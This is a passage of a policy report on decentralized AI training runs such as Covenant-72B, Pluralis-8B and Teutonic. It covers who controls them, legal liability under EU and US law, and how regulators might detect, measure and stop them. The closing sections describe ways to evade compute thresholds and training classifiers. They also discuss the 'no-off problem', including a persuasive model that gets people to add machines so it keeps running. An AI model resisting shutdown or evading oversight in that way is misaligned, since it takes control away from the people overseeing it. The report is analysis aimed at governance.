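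Steeves predicted that the exit would produce the first "headless" subnets, with no team in charge. He then rebuilt Subnet 3 himself. *Teutonic Is Live*, an article on the Bittensor community site TAO Daily, reports that he replaced Covenant AI's system within four days and renamed the subnet Teutonic. He promised to train a model with 1 trillion parameters, nearly 14 times as many as Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) linked the plan's timing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's review of a proposed investment fund that would hold TAO. If that's right, investors' wishes helped set the training schedule.

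There is no public sign that the trillion-parameter run has taken place. By August 2026, the subnet had produced a 10-billion-parameter model, the same size as INTELLECT-1. TAO Daily's later article *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* describes a 24-billion-parameter model as the next step.

Teutonic also differs from Covenant AI's system in that contributors submit whole models instead of updates to be averaged. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page that accompanies the finished model, describes a contest in which each contributor starts from the current best checkpoint, called the "king", trains it further and submits the result. Validators test every challenger on 10,000 samples of text. A challenger becomes the new king if it predicts the text better than the current one by a statistically convincing margin.

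Covenant AI said it would continue its work outside Bittensor. According to OpenAgents' own post, *OAPN #3*, some of the people connected to Covenant AI's training platform have moved toward OpenAgents.

The network therefore survived the loss of its best-known developer, which is some evidence of decentralization. A regulator who contacted Covenant AI about Subnet 3 a week later would have reached a company that no longer ran it. But the person who restarted the subnet was the co-founder whom Dare had accused of controlling everything. Perhaps another team could have restarted it as quickly, but until one does, it's hard to accept that these subnets have no one in charge.

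### Could Pluralis assemble its own model?

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B gave every contributor a complete copy of the weights. Pluralis Research wants to avoid this, because people who train a model together can't easily earn money from it if any of them can leave with a copy. It therefore split Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, into seven consecutive stages and put only one stage on each machine. Programs called trainers sent text through one machine per stage, in order, and the corrections back along the same route.

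The run described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026. In total, 176 operators contributed 330 machines. As with Covenant-72B, far fewer were active at once, because Pluralis capped the run at about 60 contributor machines. Pluralis ran another 44 machines itself.

Contributors joined through the Authorizer, a single service that Pluralis operated. It checked each machine's hardware and connection, confirmed that the machine was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software, and assigned it to a stage. An approved machine received a signed credential, which other machines could verify without contacting the Authorizer. The credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing its credential.

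Pluralis also decided what kinds of hardware to allow. It excluded nearly all data center chips, although its system could have used them, because it wanted to show that training could work on consumer hardware. Anyone with the right equipment could join in principle, but computers at 612 internet addresses tried and only 208 of them got in at least once. The main obstacle was the cap, since 89% of the rejected requests arrived when the run was full.

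Once admitted, contributors worked only on the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each middle stage. Its machines in the first and last stages supplied 30% of the run's computing power during a stable period. If its machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those, Pluralis supplied slightly more than half of the total.

Pluralis also kept control of the averaging. Several machines held copies of the same stage, and the copies drifted apart during training, so the system regularly averaged a small part of their weights. Contributors sent in these weights, but only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues say this was for reliability, because if a machine responsible for averaging dropped out during a round, nobody would receive the average for its share of the weights.

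They also write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This is true of each machine, but their own description implies that Pluralis, as a company, had access to all the weights. For the first 5,000 steps, before the run opened to the public, every machine belonged to Pluralis. After that, it still had at least four copies of each stage. Its machines also saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps so that new contributors could download their assigned stage.

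To assemble the model, Pluralis would only have had to put one copy of each of the seven stages in order. The copies of a stage differed slightly, but this wouldn't have mattered, because training also sent text through one copy of each stage. At 32 bits per weight, the model would take up about 34 gigabytes, which fits easily on a laptop.

Avraham and colleagues don't say whether Pluralis ever did this. They link to the code and a public dashboard but announce no release of the weights and report no fine-tuning. Only the company could assemble the complete Pluralis-8B model. Contributors could not have done so from the parts on their machines, even if all 176 operators had worked together, because none of them ever held the first or last stage.

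Pluralis is open about some of this. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized" and that it required specific Pluralis machines. They aim for a system that needs no central organizer, and they point to a further design for an unextractable model. Pluralis-8B shows that splitting up a model over the internet works, but not that a group can train a model without trusting the company that organizes the run.

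Pluralis is not the only group splitting models this way. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early training run for a 100-billion-parameter model, divided into 16 stages across machines around the world. If the approach spreads, who holds every stage will matter for models much larger than Pluralis-8B.

### Which controls could a future run remove?

Engineers could remove some of these points of control fairly soon. INTELLECT-1 already averaged updates without a dedicated group of machines, and its contributors passed checkpoints directly to one another, so neither job requires a central service. Pluralis could also let contributors run the first stage. In tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that their latest design made that stage about as light as a middle one. The last stage is heavier, but they expect the difference to shrink as models grow.

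These changes would have a cost, however. Contributors' machines are less reliable than Pluralis's, so more rounds of averaging would fail.

Control over who and what enters a run is harder to give up. Prime Intellect vetted contributors and then accepted their updates, while Covenant AI's system let in anyone with the hardware and vetted each update. Pluralis checked machines and their software before they joined. A run with no checks would be easy to sabotage, so a project can choose where to apply them but probably can't do without them. It could divide the checking among several validators, or settle the test in advance, as Teutonic has done. But someone still has to choose the test, and a contest to predict text will favor models that predict that text well, regardless of what else they do.

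Decisions that require judgment seem hardest to decentralize. Somebody has to propose the design and the data before there are any contributors to consult. Later, somebody has to notice that progress has stalled and decide what to change. Contributors could vote on such proposals, but the few people able to write and test the code would still have a lot of influence. Bittensor's upgrade account shows how a network with thousands of participants can depend on a handful of people for its software.

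For now, identifiable people control a decentralized run during training. Their control weakens once contributors or the public have the full weights, and they lose control of fine-tuning first. For example, someone else released *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, a chat version of the Teutonic model, under a separate account.

The table below shows who held each point of control in the three runs, and whether a future project could remove it.

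| Point of control | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Could a project remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and data | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis | Unlikely; contributors could vote, but someone must draft the plan |
| Admitting contributors | Prime Intellect approved them | Open to anyone with eight B200 chips | Pluralis's Authorizer, with a cap of about 60 machines | Yes, if the run checks updates instead |
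| Accepting updates | All connected machines counted | Validator chose up to 20 per round | Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging | Averaging, yes; checking can be shared but probably not dropped |
| Storing checkpoints | Contributors copied them from one another | Every contributor held the full model | Pluralis saved them to cloud storage | Yes |
| Paying for the work | Sponsors donated computers | Bittensor rewarded contributors in tokens | Contributors and Pluralis supplied machines; no payments reported | Yes, with donations; paid runs need rules that someone can influence |
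| Fine-tuning | Prime Intellect, with Arcee AI's tools | Covenant AI, outside the open run | None reported | Yes, once others have the weights |
| Access to the full weights | Every contributor | Every contributor | Pluralis alone | Possibly, if no party holds every stage |
| Releasing the weights | Prime Intellect published them | Covenant AI published them | No release announced | Yes, if contributors already hold full copies |

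## Who is legally responsible for a model that many parties trained?

When a large organization causes harm, many people have usually played a part, and each can truthfully say that their part was small or that they knew little about the rest. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and knew or should have known about it, however many others also helped. He rejected the easy answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole.

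The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Software errors, poor design and weak testing all contributed, and they were the work of different people. Nissenbaum feared that people would have too little reason to prevent such failures if nobody had to answer for them. She favored strict liability for defective consumer software, under which the producer pays for the harm even if nobody can show it was careless.

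The contributors to a decentralized training run may also be strangers using pseudonyms. But a legislature can avoid working out each contributor's share of the blame by choosing one party in advance and making it responsible for the whole model. The European Union has tried to do this.

### Who counts as the provider in Europe

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be a company, a person or some "other body", based anywhere in the world. Giving the model away still counts as putting it on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity.

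The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to joint projects. When different individuals or organizations develop a model for a collaboration or consortium, which then places it on the market, the provider is "usually the coordinator". It might instead be the collaboration or consortium itself, which has to be assessed case by case. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

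The rule identifies the provider fairly clearly for the decentralized runs completed so far. For example, Covenant AI organized and published Covenant-72B, so it would almost certainly be the provider. The site that hosts the files would not be the provider, because under the guidelines a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider.

The rule would work less well if nobody put their name to the model. Most contributors to a run like Covenant-72B hold a full copy of the weights, and any of them could publish a checkpoint before the coordinator does. The coordinator would then have developed the model without placing it on the market, while the contributor would have placed it on the market after doing little of the development, so neither would fit the definition of a provider neatly. If the Commission instead treated the whole group as the provider, it could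 in theory fine the group up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine would be hard to collect from a group with no bank account.

A coordinator can also clearly exclude use of its model in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product for the European market, that company becomes the model's provider. It could then be held responsible for the model, even though it had no part in the training and may know little about it.

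### Modifying a model or giving it away

The Commission doesn't want to treat everyone who alters a released model as a provider, so its test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the person modifying the model can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For most models, that is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally considers a model that can generate language to be general-purpose.

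Few modifications come close. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B used about

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

To reach a third of the original training computation, someone would have to train the model on about 370 billion more tokens. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens would take less than a thousandth of the original computation, and a person can remove a model's safeguards with far less. The Commission says the one-third figure is only indicative and the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. But in practice, a person who removes a model's safeguards and republishes it will probably not become its provider.

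A long series of small changes could also escape the rule. If ten people in turn each add 10% to the computation behind the version they received, the last version will have used about 2.6 times as much as the first, and none of the ten will have passed the threshold. Even a modifier who does become a provider usually has to document only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the risk obligations.

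Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption has several conditions:

- The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use would disqualify it.
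- The provider must not charge for the model, whether directly or by offering it only through a paid service.
- The weights, and information about the model's design and use, must be public.
- The model must not pose systemic risk.

Covenant-72B appears to qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions. Its training used about a twentieth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and its Apache license is permissive. Contributors earned tokens, but the Commission's examples of charging all concern users, who don't have to pay for this model. An unextractable model could not qualify, because nobody could publish its weights. The exemption from appointing a representative is especially awkward for decentralized projects, since European authorities may most need a local contact when a model's makers are scattered around the world.

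### How California and New York define a developer

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The part about starting to train fits a coordinator well, but the definition also refers to the computing power the person has used or intends to use. If a hundred contributors each supplied 1% of the total, a coordinator could argue that it used very little itself. A court might well reject this argument because the coordinator directed all the computation, but the text doesn't address pooled computers.

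The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. That sum would have been hard to calculate for a decentralized run in which contributors bring their own machines. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul brought the law closer to California's and adopted California's revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Few startups that coordinate decentralized runs are likely to reach that threshold, even if they train a very large model.

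Neither law has an equivalent of the Commission's consortium rule. For now this makes little practical difference, because Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much computation for either law to apply.

### Groups that claimed to have no head

American courts have already dealt with groups that said no one was in charge. Most of the cases involve a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on what the group should do and software on a blockchain carries out many of the decisions.

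A company called bZeroX ran a platform for betting on cryptocurrency prices until August 2021, when it transferred control to Ooki DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, the founders believed this would put the platform beyond the reach of American law. The CFTC sued the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without having formed a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO.

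In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick accepted that the DAO could be sued. His reason was that token holders controlled the platform, since they could vote to update its code, suspend trading and direct payments. He fined the DAO $643,542, banned further violations and ordered the removal of its website. The CFTC (2023) noted that the order also applies to outside companies that host the site or register its domain name.

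The CFTC won by default, so the judge assumed that its factual claims were true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that this limits the decision's force as a precedent. Anyone who appeared in court to defend the DAO risked identifying themselves as a member. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger had dissented from bringing the case. She objected to defining the DAO's members as only those who had voted, which she thought would discourage people from helping to run such groups.

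The defendants did fight the next major case. Lido DAO pools its users' cryptocurrency, earns rewards on it and keeps a share. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four of its investors. A company called Dolphin argued that Lido was only software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), because Samuels alleged that Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people.

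The judge found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form one whether or not they intend to. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so Samuels could pursue three investors who had helped to run Lido or had said they would. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had shown only that it had bought tokens and received some praise as a partner.

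The judge ruled before any trial and left open whether the partners were only the founders or everyone who had ever voted. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, Goldman finds it hard to see how to draw the line when every token carries a vote. Small investors could face almost unlimited liability if courts drew it broadly. He proposes that such groups form a legal entity, such as a corporation, that limits what each investor can lose.

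Both decisions concern financial rules, but a court has allowed a similar theory in a negligence case. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of the platform that became Ooki sued over losses from a hack. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed some defendants but let negligence claims continue against others whom the users alleged to be partners. If an AI model injured someone, the legal questions would be closer to those in *Sarcuni* than to the securities questions in *Samuels*.

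Software that nobody can change led to a different result. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace it, and whose users included North Korean hackers. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court decided that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law covers "property", and Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the court did not count unalterable code as property because nobody can own it or exclude others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

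Courts have, however, convicted two of the people who wrote the code. De Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), a notice from the Dutch courts, reports that judges sentenced one developer to five years and four months in prison. Blockworks identifies him as Alexey Pertsev and quotes the court's view that criminal use was foreseeable from the start. His appeal is still pending, and the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralized finance, reports hopes of a hearing in 2027. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other, more serious charges.

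Courts are still working out the details of legal responsibility in DAOs. Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2025) reports that an appeals court refused to let the partners in one DAO force token buyers into private arbitration, partly because the partners had asked too late.

### What the rulings could mean for a training run

No court in these cases considered a group that trained an AI model, so what follows is inference.

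Coordinators face the greatest legal risk. *Ooki* suggests that a startup can't shed responsibility by handing a run to its token holders, especially if they continue it as before. The Dutch case suggests that people who keep improving a system while knowing of its harmful uses may be personally liable, although judges may not extend reasoning about money laundering to AI. *Van Loon* offers coordinators little protection during training, because they can and do change the run. It is more relevant to weights that anyone can download, since no one can exclude others from using those either. But the decision depended on one word in a sanctions law, and it doesn't prevent a government from acting against the people who published the weights.

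A validator's legal position probably depends on how much discretion it has. A validator resembles a technician if it runs a fixed scoring program written by someone else, but looks more like a partner in the business if it designs the test, decides whose work to accept and takes a share of the proceeds.

The rulings give token holders a reason to stay passive. A large investor who votes and advises the team could be liable for an entire judgment, while someone who only buys tokens probably owes nothing. That is counterproductive if the goal is for more people to oversee a training run.

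Contributors who only supply computers are the least exposed to liability. Like a company that rents out machines, they carry out instructions and have no say in how the business is run, so *Samuels* gives little reason to call them partners. This could change if they are paid in tokens that carry votes and they use those votes. If unpaid volunteers train the model, the project may not be a business for profit, in which case there would be no partnership. It could still be an unincorporated association, but California generally doesn't hold members of a nonprofit association liable for its debts just because they belong to it.

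Even when several parties are clearly at fault, a court has to decide how much each one owes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes doing this by tracing the human decisions behind a model. The people who chose its objective and data, released it or used it should each pay according to how specific their intentions were and how far they could foresee the harm. In decentralized training, this test would put most of the responsibility on the coordinator, because contributors mainly carry out its choices.

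Hilbert admits that proving each party's share is an open problem, and his example involves only four named companies and a user. He suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, which makes each polluter liable for the full cost unless it can show that its share was smaller. That could help a victim who has found some of the contributors, but it would not help anyone find the rest. It might also seem harsh to make a person who lent a few machines prove that their updates were harmless.

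### Product liability in Europe

The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not compensation. For compensation, the most important change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

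The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, much as Nissenbaum wanted, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to their property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. They can't claim for purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim at all. Victims normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

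The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company later builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software and the volunteers who wrote it are not. A commercial supplier of a defective component can be liable alongside the company that used it, and the victim can then recover the full amount from either.

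Decentralized projects can be hard to place on either side of this line. A startup that charges for access to its model is clearly commercial, but one that gives the model away and holds tokens that gain value when the model does well is harder to classify. In *Samuels*, Judge Chhabria accepted that Lido had a financial interest in sales of its tokens between other people, because demand raised the price. A European court might reason similarly about free models, but it would be interpreting a different law.

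The Commission had also proposed a law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Those claims therefore depend on each country's negligence law.

### An example: a dangerous answer in Germany

Suppose that in January 2027 an American startup finishes a permissionless training run about the size of Covenant-72B and publishes the weights under an open-source license. A German company uses the model in an app that gives medical advice. The app recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and a user who takes it is hospitalized.

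The German company is the easiest party to compel because it has an address and controls the app. National authorities can require it to correct the product or take it off the market. The EU's AI Office could treat the startup as the model's provider, but it would have little to enforce. The provider of an open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold has duties about copyright and the summary of training content, and a bad medical answer breaches neither. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk despite its size, but one injury is unlikely to justify that. Even if the startup agreed to withdraw the model, other people would keep their copies.

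The German company is also the most likely to have to pay. It sold the app, so it is liable for a defect even if the fault lies entirely in the model. The patient could also sue the startup if a court decided that the free release was commercial. Suing the contributors would be nearly hopeless. The patient would have to identify a contributor behind a pseudonym and then show that this person's updates caused the error, even though a run like Covenant-72B blends many contributors' updates in every round.

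Now suppose there is no app, and the patient downloaded the model and ran it on a home computer. If volunteers trained it without any commercial activity, the directive doesn't apply. The patient would have to sue for negligence under national law, which requires naming a defendant and offering some proof of carelessness. If a startup released the model commercially but has since closed, there may be nobody left who can pay compensation. The directive allows member states to compensate victims from a public fund when no liable business can be found or the business is insolvent, but it doesn't require them to create one.

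## Can a decentralized run be found, measured and stopped?

Many duties in AI law apply only once training computation reaches a threshold, so a regulator has to know that a run exists and how large it is. This has been easy for the decentralized runs completed so far, because their organizers recruited contributors in public and published the results. It would be harder if organizers tried to hide a run, and a regulator that found it might still have trouble stopping it.

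### Measuring a run

Engineers estimate training computation with a rule of thumb,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

By this rule, training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly five times the European Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model, but only about 1/21 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 1/210 of the threshold in California and New York.

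The table applies the same rule to other runs. Consilience is a model that the startup Nous Research trained over the internet with approved contributors. Marin is an open project whose largest run began in September 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). A foundation named after Lori Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, donated the computing power.

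| Run | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | One company, five data centers |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Decentralized |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Decentralized |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Decentralized |
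| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Decentralized |
| Marin | 23 billion | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | One project, donated computing power |

A model's size is a poor guide to how much computation went into training it. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less computation, because Cruz and colleagues stopped training after two days. Marin's model has 535 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights on each token. Its training computation is about a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but putting all 535 billion parameters into the formula would give 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the threshold.

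The planned successor to the Teutonic model could cause the same confusion. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by Hugging Face user greyAll, describes a model with about 110 billion parameters, of which roughly 7.3 billion are used for each token. Its weights are still random. To use as much computation as Covenant-72B did, it would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Covenant-72B.

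Some ways of training don't fit the formula well. The first Teutonic model came out of a contest in which only 203 of 2,163 challengers won, according to Dendrite Holdings. The final model inherits only the winners' training, so its total computation depends heavily on whether one also counts the losers' work. The formula also covers only the computation used to update the model's weights. In INTELLECT-2, the contributors who generated practice attempts used about four times as much computation as that, according to Epoch AI.

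Closed models are often harder to measure than these public ones. The calculation above requires only the size of Covenant-72B and the size of its training data, but outsiders have to estimate both numbers for most frontier models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

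### Will decentralized runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

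Epoch AI thought this was unlikely to happen within the decade. It expected engineers to solve most of the technical problems, but doubted that decentralized projects could gather enough chips. It compared them first with Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, that network could have carried out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI then compared them with Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy one very large AI data center, capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, which would keep the trend going for another three to six years.

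In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long of Pluralis Research (2024) also used Bitcoin as a comparison, but compared electricity use instead of cost and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Long inferred that paying contributors could bring together far more computing power than any company owns. But on Epoch AI's figures, AI hardware costs roughly 17 times as much per watt as Bitcoin hardware, so the same payments would attract much less of it. Long's comparison with Meta is also out of date, because companies are now building gigawatt-scale sites.

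Growth since Epoch AI's estimate has been slower than the trend. A 20-fold increase on Consilience would be almost 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and no larger decentralized run appears to have finished since. But one year is a short period, and a single large run could return growth to the trend.

A decentralized run can pass a legal threshold without reaching the frontier. A network with the peak capacity of Folding@home could pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. A fixed threshold also misses increasingly capable models as training methods improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train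 today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and its developer would no longer have to notify the Commission.

### Finding a run

Frontier data centers are hard to hide. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues compare to the electricity use of about 80,000 households. Satellite images show the buildings, grid data shows the demand, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat. But electricity use doesn't reveal what the computers are doing, because climate simulations and financial models also need a lot of power. Ansari found no study of how often monitoring electricity would raise a false alarm.

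These methods would not have detected Covenant-72B. At about a kilowatt per Nvidia B200 chip, the 24 or so participants active in a typical round used around 200 kilowatts between them, about a five-hundredth of 100 megawatts. But finding the run didn't require a satellite, because strangers have to hear about a permissionless run before they can join it. An official with the right hardware could also have joined and received a full copy of the model.

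The harder case is a single well-funded developer that wants to avoid oversight. Rahman concludes that splitting a run across many sites can weaken rules based on compute thresholds. Such a run would be distributed but not decentralized, because one developer would control it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international agreement to restrict AI training. The evidence is a simulation that extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, so its exact figures for the largest runs are very uncertain.

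Cloud companies could help find such a developer. They already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing, and Ansari considers these records usable for oversight today. Governments could also require the companies to check who a customer is, who owns the customer's business and what the chips are for. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip use and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. They could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. For a public decentralized run, the identity checks could also reveal who is behind a contributor's pseudonym. But each cloud company can monitor only its own customers, and none can monitor machines that people own themselves.

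The United States has already tried to give cloud companies this role. An October 2023 executive order called for them to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari also mentions proposed US rules to restrict cloud services that would let companies barred from buying advanced chips use similar computing power. Such restrictions concern who gets the computing power, so they could expose some large customers without revealing every training run. They would also suit a shared run poorly, because its contributors give their computing power to a common project instead of selling it to one company.

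Software could also recognize training from the way a chip behaves. In tests that Ansari describes, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use and memory traffic. That may not be accurate enough for routine monitoring. If one job in 100 were a training run, and the classifier misjudged 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would raise about five false alarms for every run it found. The tests also took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to disguise their work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes newer work on that problem by Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, whose classifier doesn't read the data on a chip. They also propose a way to build classifiers that can detect disguised training.

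Tracking chips would avoid the need to watch every job. A registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner from the factory onward. Fewer than two dozen factories made such chips in 2023, which makes a registry more practical. The chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives an answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system, with several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years.

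But a registry would miss many chips already in use, and it might leave out consumer graphics cards, which made up most of the contributors' hardware in Pluralis-8B.

People who know about a secret run could report it. Rahman argues that running many sites takes more staff than running one, and any of them might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman wants to extend the idea to unauthorized training. MIRI calls whistleblower protection easy to introduce because it requires no new technology. But California's SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a worker at a startup like Covenant AI, because it applies only to developers of much larger models.

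Rahman rates chip tracking and whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups. Against governments, Rahman rates chip tracking as medium and whistleblower programs as low, because a program in one country can't easily protect people in another. Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections and registering groups of chips by memory as well as speed. Limits on internet speed would place an extreme burden on everyone else, and Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to achieve very little. These ratings are one researcher's judgments, since no government has yet tried most of these measures on a training run.

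### The no-off problem

A regulator would find it harder to end a dangerous run or service on a shared network than in a company, where a few people can order the servers switched off. Long points out that a model on a shared network keeps running as long as the remaining participants have enough machines to hold it. Long named this the "no-off problem" and considered it the greatest long-term risk of the kind of training Pluralis is developing.

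Paying contributors makes a run harder to stop. In Long's design, contributors earn part-ownership of the model, so those who leave give up future income, and more of it if the model is very capable. For the run to stop, newcomers would also have to decline to replace them. Long worries especially about a model that is good at influencing people, because it could persuade them to add more machines.

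Recent runs have coped well with departures. Avraham and colleagues report that contributors' machines left the Pluralis-8B run 607 times in 40 days, about 15 times a day, and training continued. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more participants active than they needed in each round, so a replacement was ready whenever someone dropped out. Removing contributors one at a time would have been a slow way to stop either run. But Pluralis could have stopped its run in moments, because it alone operated the first and last parts of the model.

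Some evidence also suggests that payment keeps people in a network. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells services to blockchain developers, reports that about 70% of all TAO tokens remained committed to Bittensor after Covenant AI left in April 2026. To prevent another sudden exit, Bittensor's co-founder proposed later that month that subnet owners lock up tokens for months or years in return for voting power, which would shrink if they stopped renewing the commitment. If Bittensor adopted the rule, it could also penalize an owner who wanted to leave because a model had become dangerous.

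A lack of money can also end a run. Cruz estimates that the eight B200 chips required of each Covenant-72B participant cost about $50 an hour to rent, or $1,200 a day. A contributor who rents them will probably leave if the tokens stop covering the rent. Orion-100B, which cost far less per hour, ended after two days because its operator didn't want to keep paying. The no-off problem is therefore most serious for a model valuable enough to pay for itself, and no decentralized project has clearly produced one.

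Long suggests that if contributors' work gets only occasional checks, outsiders could, as a last resort, spend money to join a dangerous run and ruin it with bad updates. Better checks would protect the run from ordinary sabotage, but they would also remove this option. Long writes that the only remaining option might then be physical action, such as disrupting communications. Bad updates would not affect a model that had already finished training.

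### Three different things to stop

Stopping a model can mean halting its training, closing a service that runs it, or recalling copies of its weights. How difficult each is depends on who has the weights.

| | Company that keeps its weights | Open-weight release | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
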